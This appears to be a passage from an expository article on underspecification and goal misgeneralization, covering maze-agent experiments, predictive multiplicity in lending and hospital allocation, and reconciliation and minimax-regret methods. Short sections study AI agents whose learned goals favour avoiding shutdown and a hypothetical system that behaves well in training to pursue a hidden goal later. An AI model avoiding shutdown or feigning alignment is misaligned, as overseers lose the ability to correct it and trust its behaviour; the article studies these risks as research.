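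A supervised model can also fail coherently. Some of Zhao and colleagues' six-layer language models scored 0% on sentences where the two grammar rules conflict, because they applied the wrong rule every time. Agents can do more harm with a consistent mistake because they can keep acting on it, but their mistake can have the same origin as a supervised model's.

### When every seed fails in the same way

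Langosco and colleagues saw consistent behaviour across seeds in all four of their games. This seems to count against underspecification, because D'Amour and colleagues identify underspecification by variation between seeds and expect structural failures to recur across seeds.

Two explanations are possible when every training run produces a mouse that seeks the corner. The set of good policies may contain many cheese-seekers that training almost never finds, because the network learns positions more easily than objects. Or the set may contain no cheese-seekers. For example, if the network is so small that learning to recognize cheese makes it worse at navigating, a cheese-seeking mouse would take more wrong turns and get less reward in training, so every run would produce a corner-seeker.

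| | Strong inductive bias | Structural failure |
|---|---|---|
| Best training return of a cheese-seeker | Same as a corner-seeker's | Lower by more than ε |
| Cheese-seekers in the Rashomon set | Yes | No |
| Effect of new seeds | Almost none | Almost none |
| A way to get a cheese-seeker without changing the mazes | Change what the network learns most easily | Use a larger network, or accept a lower return |

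Both kinds of mouse would fit the definitions of goal misgeneralization in Langosco et al. and Shah et al., because neither definition requires the intended goal to earn as much reward in training as the unintended one. Goal misgeneralization can therefore include some structural failures, so not all of it is underspecification.

To tell the explanations apart, the designers need a cheese-seeking mouse, which they can train with the same network on mazes where the cheese moves around. They then run it and the corner-seeking mouse in the original mazes, with the cheese in the corner, and compare their returns. If the cheese-seeker comes within ε of the corner-seeker, it belongs to the Rashomon set, and inductive bias explains why ordinary training never returns it. If the difference in return has a standard deviation of 0.2 across mazes, 10,000 mazes are enough to measure the average difference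 to within about 0.004.

A positive result would settle the matter. If the cheese-seeker earned less, the question would remain open, because the designers might have trained it badly and a better one might exist. They would have to give it a fair amount of practice in the original mazes, and perhaps try several random seeds, before concluding that the failure was structural.

An experiment by Abdel Sadek and colleagues provides strong evidence for inductive bias in a similar maze. They moved the cheese away from the corner in between 0.001% and 10% of the training mazes. A corner-seeking mouse earns slightly less than a cheese-seeking one in such training, so a structural failure cannot explain why training would produce a corner-seeker. Yet ordinary training on randomly chosen mazes kept producing goal misgeneralization until the share of changed mazes reached about 10%. The network could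 learn the intended goal, because agents with the same design learned it when every training maze had the cheese away from the corner.

Part of this bias may come from stopping training too early. In another of their maze experiments, the cheese usually sat on a dish. Ordinary training produced the intended goal once the two were apart in about 1% of the mazes, and training for much longer lowered that threshold slightly.

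Whether a failure recurs in every seed also depends on the test. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained mostly agreed when the line was red but split when it was green, so a developer who tried only the red line might have concluded that the preference was built into the task. The results for the two colours were much more alike on black backgrounds, so the background textures may have made the red-line result look more uniform.

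### Policies without a single goal

Neither a prediction model nor a policy needs a goal to belong to a Rashomon set. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the behaviour stays coherent. In each of their examples, they required the model to score nearly optimally on some non-trivial task in the new setting. Because they define goals relative to a setting, the same policy can have one goal in training and another in deployment.

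One of their examples shows that an agent can learn a goal that fits its training but works poorly in longer episodes. In a simple grid world, the agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but a shield destroyed the next monster that attacked. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were worth collecting. When they ran it for 200 steps, the monsters were often all gone after the first 25, but the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples.

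Shah and colleagues describe a spectrum of goals that fit the short episodes, from preferring shields only when monsters are around to always preferring them. In the long episodes, the agent behaved as if its goal were between these two. It collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes, but it did not ignore apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included situations without monsters, behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

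Even one training run need not produce one goal throughout the system, since the policy and the critic in CoinRun learned different proxies.

Some agents' behavior fits a single description better than their training required. The agents in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* ranked new objects fairly consistently, although nothing in training rewarded them for being consistent.

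The link between goal misgeneralization and underspecification holds even though goals are only a convenient way to talk about some policies. The near-optimality condition applies to policies whether or not they have goals. Goal misgeneralization covers the failures that a goal describes well, which excludes a mouse getting stuck against a wall in an unfamiliar maze.

### The same goal with different beliefs

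Even if an agent has one fixed goal, its past behaviour may not determine what it will do next. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the training environment, and that an observer can see those effects too.

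The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Patients come in five equally common types. The AI and the observer see each patient's blood pressure, which has two levels, and whether the treatment works, but not the patient's type.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure level | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
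| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so an AI that must give everyone the same treatment will choose B. Suppose a second drug now puts every patient at level 1. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but nobody has seen how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at that level. Under one internal model that fits all the data, B will work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. Under another, A will work for 80% and B for 40%. Two AIs with these models would both want patients to recover and would both have chosen B in training, but one would choose B and the other A for patients who take the second drug.

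The observer can still work out limits on each treatment's success rate. B works for 40% of patients if it fails for everyone whose response is unknown, and for 100% if it succeeds for all of them. The range for A is 20% to 80%. (The same reasoning gave the lender a range of 54% to 94% for the share of applicants who would repay.) An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than another treatment's worst case, which isn't true here because the ranges overlap. If more than two thirds of the patients had already been at level 1, with the same success rates there, the observer could have ruled out A.

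Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, the observer can't rule anything out, no matter how much past behaviour they have seen.

The paper also considers an AI that pursues a proxy for recovery. The proxy counts at least 90% of recoveries as successes. With the original goal, B might be worse than A by up to 0.40 in expected utility, and A might be worse than B by up to 0.80. With the proxy, these figures rise to 0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both rise to 1, the largest possible difference, and past behaviour does not help predict the AI's choice.

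Friedl and colleagues object that this analysis covers only proxies that remain correlated with the intended outcome after the shift. Bellot and colleagues reply that their limits already allow for uncertainty about that relationship after the shift. At least in the example, the 90% figure describes patients in training. Those already at level 1 respond as before, and the limits allow for the worst case for everyone else.

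These results imply that training can leave open a combination of goal and beliefs, not just the goal, and either could explain a surprising choice. The definition of goal misgeneralization narrows the possibilities by requiring the AI to be competent in the new situation. Friedl and colleagues cite Richens and Everitt's proof that an agent able to act optimally under every shift must have learned how its environment works. If the medical AI chose the wrong treatment because it misjudged the second drug, that would be a failure of capability. It would count as goal misgeneralization only if the AI understood the drug and chose the treatment for some purpose other than recovery. Someone watching only its prescriptions might not be able to tell which had happened.

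### Counting the goals that fit

For an infinite class, a Rashomon ratio requires a rule for weighting the models, and there is no agreed rule for weighting goals. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, although their own definition of goal misgeneralization needs one.

Krakovna and Kramar treat every goal in the training-compatible set as equally likely, which is the simplest choice. They use this assumption to study whether an agent in an unfamiliar situation would let itself be shut down. Suppose the agent can either shut down or move to any of n states that it can keep revisiting. If a goal makes shutting down the best choice, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward for one of those n states makes it better to avoid shutdown, because the agent can collect the shutdown reward only once but can return to the other state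 repeatedly.

Each goal that favours shutdown therefore has n counterparts that favour avoiding it. None of the states involved occurred in training, so all the counterparts fit the training equally well. Avoiding shutdown is best for at least half of the goals if n = 1, and for at least 90% if n = 9. (The proof also assumes that no reward is negative and that the agent gives enough weight to the future.)

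The percentage depends on how the researchers describe the world. If they treated one room as nine separate squares, the guaranteed share would rise from 50% to 90%, even though the agent and the room were the same. Changing the scale of the lender's cutoffs similarly altered the share of good rules. Krakovna and Kramar list the equal weighting among their simplifying assumptions and call for work on whether such assumptions hold.

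Brown and Young's experiments suggest that training does not draw goals at random from all those that fit. If it did, an agent's preferences between new objects would be unrelated to the goals it had trained on. Instead, agents tended to prefer objects that resembled their earlier goals.

Counting the goals that fit training is even harder for very capable agents. Shah and colleagues imagine a system with an undesired goal that knows its developers will shut it down if it behaves badly. It would act as intended throughout training so that it could pursue its own goal later. Almost any goal could lead such a system to behave well in training, so an enormous number of goals would fit, though that alone would not make such a system likely.

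### Measures that carry over

Measures that compare behaviour do not require anyone to count goals. Designers can measure pairwise disagreement by retraining an agent with new seeds and recording how often two of the resulting agents go to different places. Ambiguity is less useful here, because a near-optimal policy can do anything in mazes that never occurred in training. Nearly every new maze is therefore ambiguous unless the designers restrict the class of policies.

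The closest equivalent of discrepancy is the worst-case loss among near-optimal policies:

W(ε) = max over π in P(ε) of [V_new(best) − V_new(π)]

where V_new is the expected return in deployment under the intended goal. Like discrepancy, it looks for the single good member that would cause the most trouble, and it requires no probabilities over goals.

It is easy to calculate if the class contains only mice that head for either the cheese or the corner in each maze. Suppose the two destinations conflict in a share α of the training mazes and a share β of the deployment mazes, and heading for the corner loses c of the possible return each time they conflict. A mouse that heads for the corner in a fraction q of the mazes with a conflict has these expected losses:

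loss in training = αqc

loss in deployment = βqc

The mouse is near-optimal if αqc ≤ ε, so when α is above zero, q can be as large as ε/(αc), up to a maximum of 1. Putting that value into the second line gives

W(ε) = the smaller of βc and (β/α)ε

If the goals never conflict in training, α is zero and W(ε) = βc for any tolerance. With β = 90% and c = 0.8, as in the earlier example, the worst-case losses are:

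| Training mazes with a conflict | ε = 0 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 2% | 0 | 0.045 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers the cases where α is no larger than ε, but the formula also applies when α is larger than ε. If 2% of the training mazes contain conflicts, then for each unit of return the mouse is allowed to lose in training, it can lose up to 45 units in deployment.

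The same formula works for the lender. Suppose applicants with no credit history make up 2% of its records and 90% of the applicants at its new branch. Suppose also that two rules perform equally well on everyone else, but one makes 80 more errors than the other per 100 applicants with no credit history. That rule's error rate is then 1.6 percentage points higher in the records and 72 points higher at the branch. The calculation is the same whether or not the system has a goal, which is the best mathematical reason to treat the two problems together.

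The formula assumes that the same kinds of mazes with a conflict occur in training and deployment. If some kinds occur only in deployment, a mouse that can recognize them can head for the corner in those mazes without doing any worse in training, and the worst case may be higher. The result also depends on which policies the designers allow. If they allow every possible policy, the worst case will usually include mice that sit still in all unfamiliar mazes, and we can learn little about goals from such mice.

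The worst-case loss also doesn't measure how often the worst case happens. If one training run in 1,000 produces a corner-seeking mouse and the rest produce cheese-seeking mice, the expected loss in deployment is about 0.0007, but the worst-case loss is still 0.72.

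## Choosing among good models and ruling some out

A lender with several equally good models still has to decide about each applicant. It can choose a model that offers something besides accuracy, such as a rule that applicants can understand. It can also try to resolve the models' disagreements by combining the models, correcting them, or collecting data that rules some out.

### Simpler and fairer models

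Rudin and colleagues see a large Rashomon set mainly as an opportunity. FICO released its credit histories for a competition to explain black-box models, which are too complicated for people to follow. The organizers thought no model could be both accurate and easy to understand. Rudin and colleagues report that a program took eight seconds to find a single decision tree with seven leaves that is about 72% accurate, close to the best of the complicated models.

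Rudin learned the value of simple models while predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and electrical data going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power engineers could discuss with her team. The engineers' comments helped the team fix the data, and the predictions improved.

A full list of good models also makes it easier to add requirements. The lender can keep only the trees that never penalize a higher income, or pick the one with the smallest gap in error rates between groups. Without a list, it would have to solve a new optimization problem each time someone objected to the latest model. Anyone with the list can also test a claim that no fairer model is equally accurate. This matters in American discrimination law because a company may be liable if a less discriminatory alternative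 would have served the same purpose (Jain, Wang and colleagues, *Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025).

Rudin and colleagues limit their argument to tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as loan defaults. Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks do best on tasks with little noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph.

Even for noisy data, "no cost in accuracy" means a cost no larger than the tolerance ε. The gain in fairness can also be partly an illusion. If 100 models are equally fair, and sampling error shifts each one's measured gap between groups by about 2 percentage points, the best-looking model will seem about 5 points fairer than it is. (This assumes independent errors. Good models share many mistakes, so the illusion would usually be smaller.)

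### Places in a care programme

Jain and colleagues tested some of these promises in a setting where qualified people outnumber the places available. Suppose ten people apply for five places, six of them qualify, and a model selects four of the six and one other person. There are 15 ways to choose four of the six and 4 ways to choose one of the rest, so 60 possible selections are equally useful. Jain and colleagues call this allocation multiplicity, and they ask how many of these selections the good models can produce.

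They used a partly synthetic version of records from a large academic hospital, which had selected patients for extra care. In each of 250 simulations, 1,000 patients competed for places. The models predicted who would have at least a certain number of chronic illnesses the following year, and the patients with the highest scores got the places. The researchers looked for good models in four ways and kept those whose loss was within 0.01 of the best. These results are for 250 places when 32% of patients qualified:

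| | Different features | Resampled training data | Shuffled data order | Altered weights | All equally useful selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good models found | 1,674 | 997 | 959 | 999 | – |
| Different selections they made | 502 | 997 | 75 | 54 | – |
| Lowest ratio of illnesses, Black to white patients selected | 1.12 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Chance that two selections treat a patient alike | 95% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 80% |
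| Qualified patients never selected | 10% | 16% | 29% | 27% | 0% |

A ratio above 1 means that the Black patients who got places were sicker than the white patients who did. None of the four methods found a selection that avoided this, although such selections existed. A patient refused by one hospital would gain little from applying to another that used a different good model. Even with hundreds of models to choose from, 10% to 29% of qualified patients never got a place.

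One reason is that all the good models gave Black patients lower scores than equally sick white patients, so choosing among them could not remove the difference.

The comparison is demanding because finding all the equally useful selections requires knowing which patients will turn out to qualify, which the hospital doesn't know when it chooses. The study therefore shows how far the models fell short of what was possible in hindsight, and a better model may not exist. The shortfall in fairness also depended on how scarce places were. With only 100 places, the models with different features found selections with ratios between 0.90 and 0.97.

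Jain and colleagues suggest using a lottery for some of the places. In one version, the patients with the highest scores get three quarters of the places, and a weighted lottery among the next-highest assigns the rest. In the setting shown in the table, 86.9% of the patients it selected were qualified, compared with 87.3% to 87.7% for the good models, and the lowest ratio was 1.11. They say that the lottery beat all four methods on every measure of fairness, but their results include exceptions. When 55% of patients qualified, the models with different features reached a ratio of 1.10, compared with 1.14 for the lottery.

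### Averaging, voting and abstaining

A lender that cannot justify choosing one model may prefer to combine several. Breiman suggested this because a combination may predict better than any of its members, but it may also predict worse. The lender's three rules, based on income, credit score and years in the current job, make 7 errors each. A majority vote is wrong whenever at least two rules are wrong. The three pairs of rules share 4, 3 and 2 mistakes. If no applicant is misjudged by all three rules, the shared mistakes involve nine different applicants and the vote makes 9 errors. If all three rules misjudge the same two applicants, the vote makes only 5.

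Fisher and colleagues point out that combining models may only shift the ambiguity from the choice of model to the choice of combination, because many combinations may fit the data well. Averaging also keeps any tendency that the models share. In the hospital study, the patients selected by averaging the good models were older than those in a typical selection that was equally useful.

The lender could instead abstain when its models disagree and send those cases to a person, as Cooper and colleagues have proposed. It would then refer 12 of its 100 applicants. The three rules agree about the other 88 and misjudge at most two of them, an error rate of about 2% instead of 7%. Abstaining is practical only when the models disagree about few cases. On COMPAS, where good linear classifiers disagreed about 44% of people, a person would have to make nearly half of the decisions.

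### Using one model to correct another

In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) treat a conflict between two models as evidence against at least one of them. Nobody can observe a borrower's true risk of default, since she either repays or doesn't. But the lender can observe how often a large group defaults, and if one model predicts a higher risk than the other for everyone in the group, they cannot both be right about the group's default rate.

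Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. For 200 of them, model A predicts a 30% risk of default each, and model B predicts 10%. Of those 200, 48 (24%) defaulted. Model B was further off, so the lender raises model B's predictions for this group by 14 percentage points, to 24%. The models now differ by 6 points instead of 20.

The correction also makes model B more accurate. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1). If a group makes up a share μ of the population and a model's average prediction for it is off by Δ, correcting the group's predictions by Δ lowers the model's Brier score by μΔ². Here the reduction is 0.2 × 0.14², or about 0.004.

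The general argument takes the same steps. Suppose two models differ by more than ε about a share α of the population. (In this procedure, ε is a difference between predictions rather than between losses.) Divide these people into two groups, according to which model gives the higher risk. At least one group contains α/2 of the population or more, and within it the models' averages differ by more than ε. The true average can't be within ε/2 of both, so correcting the worse model lowers its Brier score by at least

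(α/2) × (ε/2)² = αε²/8

The lender repeats this until the models' predictions differ by more than ε for less than a share α of people. The process must end, because each correction lowers a score that cannot fall below zero. For anyone whose predictions still differ by more than ε, Roth and colleagues suggest consulting a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours that person. Either option would cost too much if there were many such people.

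This is consistent with the finding that equally good models often conflict, because those models come from a fixed class, such as linear classifiers, while a corrected model can fall outside it. A lender that needs a short, readable rule may therefore be unable to use the corrected model. The method also needs groups large enough to have a reliable average, and the six applicants on whom the lender's first two rules conflict are too few.

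In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure 4,517 times on pairs of models with similar accuracy, using five public data sets. In each pair, the models' predictions initially differed by more than 20 percentage points for at least 5% of people. The theory allowed for between 344 and 5,256 corrections, but the procedure always finished within seven rounds, and it nearly always removed every difference larger than 20 points. Smaller differences could remain, and some would still put the two predictions for an applicant on opposite sides of a cutoff.

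To combine more than two models, Behzad and colleagues reconcile a pair, keep one of the results, and reconcile it with the next model. The final Brier score was on average 0.03 lower than for a majority vote, but 0.13 higher than for a simple average. The lender no longer has to choose a model, but still has to choose the order in which to reconcile them, which affects the error. On income data, one order gave an error of 0.146 and another 0.155.

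### Reconciling 25 models

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, published in January 2026, tests three methods that can work separately or together.

- **Outlier correction** looks for cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the average prediction of the good models. It flips the outcome if the case is in the training data, and replaces it with the average prediction if the case is in the validation data.
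- **Local patching** compares a model's predictions with the outcomes of similar validation cases. If the model is usually too high or too low for them, the method shifts its prediction.
- **Pairwise reconciliation** starts with the two models that disagree most and corrects the one that does worse where they disagree. It moves that model partly towards the outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models, and keeps the change only if the validation loss falls.

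In the earlier example, suppose the average prediction of all the models for the 200 applicants is 20%. Model B's prediction is 14 points below the true default rate and 10 points below this average. If the two gaps count equally, Model B's predictions rise by 12 points.

The researchers trained several kinds of model on four data sets and kept the best 25 for each. They measured how often two of the 25 differed by more than five percentage points. The table gives relative changes, with accuracy compared to a simple average of the original 25 models.

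| Data set | Reconciliation: disagreement | Reconciliation: accuracy | Patching: disagreement | Patching: accuracy | All three: disagreement | All three: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | −99.7% | +0.3% | −40.0% | −0.5% | −98.8% | +0.3% |
| COMPAS | −99.8% | −0.7% | −18.9% | −1.8% | −99.0% | −0.7% |
| Moving house | −90.5% | +1.0% | −20.8% | −0.8% | −87.7% | +0.9% |
| Travel time to work | −96.1% | +2.6% | −21.9% | −4.2% | −95.6% | +2.4% |

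Reconciliation accounted for nearly all of the effect. The researchers recommend combining it with patching because reconciliation can't correct a bias that all the models share. As evidence, they report that patching reduced the average gap between a prediction and the outcomes of the 30 most similar validation cases. But this measure favors overconfident predictions. If 30% of similar applicants defaulted, a predicted default risk of 30% has an average gap of 0.42, while a prediction of 0% has a gap of 0.30. Majority voting, which corrects nothing, reduced this gap more than any other method on all four data sets.

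The researchers also suggest training one interpretable model to imitate the reconciled predictions. Rudin and colleagues warn that imitating an already chosen model usually involves a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, so this last step could lose some of the gains.

### Models that agree and are wrong

Roth and colleagues say that their procedure guarantees agreement, not truth. For example, each day might have a 50% chance of rain, or someone might have picked all the rainy days at random in advance. Nobody could tell from weather records which is the case. Two forecasters who always say 50% would agree with each other either way, but if the days were picked in advance, a forecaster who knew the list would be right every day.

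Outlier correction can hide mistakes that all the good models share. If every good model gives an applicant a high risk of default and she repays, the method may relabel her as having defaulted. This helps if the original record was wrong, but otherwise it removes evidence against the models.

Reconciliation also cannot detect conflicts that appear only off-distribution, such as those between lending rules at the new branch or between cheese-seeking and corner-seeking mice. The designers need information about other mazes to choose between the mice.

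### Asking which goal was intended

In the early 2020s, researchers began training several hypotheses at once that all fit the training data but give different answers in new situations. Lee, Yao and Finn did this for supervised learning in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. Their network has several output layers, called heads, which all learn to predict the labelled training cases correctly. On a second, unlabelled set of cases, training penalizes the mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

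Two heads that always agree have high mutual information, and so do two that always disagree, because in both cases you can predict one head's answer from the other's. The penalty is lowest when their answers are unrelated. In the mouse example, the unlabelled cases could be pictures of mazes with the cheese in various places. One head might learn to recognize success by the cheese and another by the corner.

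The designers then ask a person to label cases where the heads give different answers. One correct label is enough to choose between two hypotheses, and three can be enough to choose among eight if each label rules out half of those remaining. This method works only if one of the heads has learned the intended goal and the unlabelled cases include situations where the goals conflict.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained an agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. Their program, ACE, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. It used the images from those levels to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. It could show a person a typical high-scoring image for each so that they could choose the correct reward.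 The agent then trained on the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing the average of both rewards | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

After one answer, the agent therefore got the coin much more often than it would have by accident, and it would turn back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained on the true reward in such levels would have done, so it is unclear how many misses came from the wrong goal and how many from a lack of skill. ACE is also proprietary, and the paper doesn't explain how it finds its two candidates, so the result is hard to reproduce.

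### Training against an adversary

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use training levels, rather than questions, to rule out the corner-seeking mouse. A policy's regret in a maze is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible there. In their method, an adversary chooses mazes where the current policy has high regret, and the policy trains on those. If the mouse ignores cheese in the middle of a maze, the adversary keeps supplying such mazes until going to the cheese brings more reward than ignoring it. The method aims to minimize the policy's maximum regret, an objective they call minimax expected regret.

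High regret is a better criterion than low return for choosing mazes. If a wall surrounds the cheese, every mouse gets zero return. An adversary that minimizes return would choose this maze, even though the mouse can learn nothing from it. The regret is also zero, because no mouse could do better, so an adversary that maximizes regret will choose a different maze.

Under the ordinary training objective, a mouse within a tolerance of 0.05 could lose more than 0.72 in deployment (Theorem 1). Using minimax regret as the objective prevents this (Theorem 2). If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its return in deployment is within ε of the best possible, whatever the proxy goal and however common the distinguishing levels become. With the same tolerance, the mouse would lose at most 0.05.

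The proof is short. The policy can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a regret of zero. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε on every distribution of levels. The deployment distribution is one of them. (If the policy can't see the whole level, the bound has to allow for the regret that no single policy could avoid.)

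The theorem covers only levels that the adversary can choose, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train in distinguishing levels once the adversary has identified them. The designers don't have to know the proxy goal or find those levels themselves. But the method can't work if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to other approaches, such as an agent that detects unfamiliar situations and asks an expert for help.

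They also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. That is reasonable in the cheese example, but it fails for the model that checks computer code if the only labels come from an engineer who misses some faults. A model that reported those faults would have high regret by her labels, so the adversary would select the code she misjudges, and training on it would teach the model to repeat her mistakes.

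### Results in the grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three small grid worlds: cheese in a corner, cheese on a dish, and keys and chests. They compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversary. The simpler one stores high-regret levels from the training distribution and replays them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to the stored levels.

An adversary needs an estimate of the best possible return in each level. The researchers tried a practical estimate, which was the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, and also the exact value, which they got from a program that solves the level.

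In the corner maze, ordinary training avoided goal misgeneralization when about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing. All the regret-based methods avoided it at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret avoided it in all three worlds at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. The simpler adversary was more limited because it could replay a distinguishing level only after drawing one by chance. In another experiment, ACCEL could change ordinary levels into distinguishing ones and could then succeed even when the original training levels included none.

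The practical estimate worked poorly in keys and chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels there have few chests, so an agent rarely gets a high return by luck. Suppose an agent could open three chests but has never opened more than one. Its best result so far matches its current result, so its estimated regret is zero and the adversary drops the level, even though the agent leaves two chests unopened. The exact estimate avoids this error, but it requires a program that can already solve every level.
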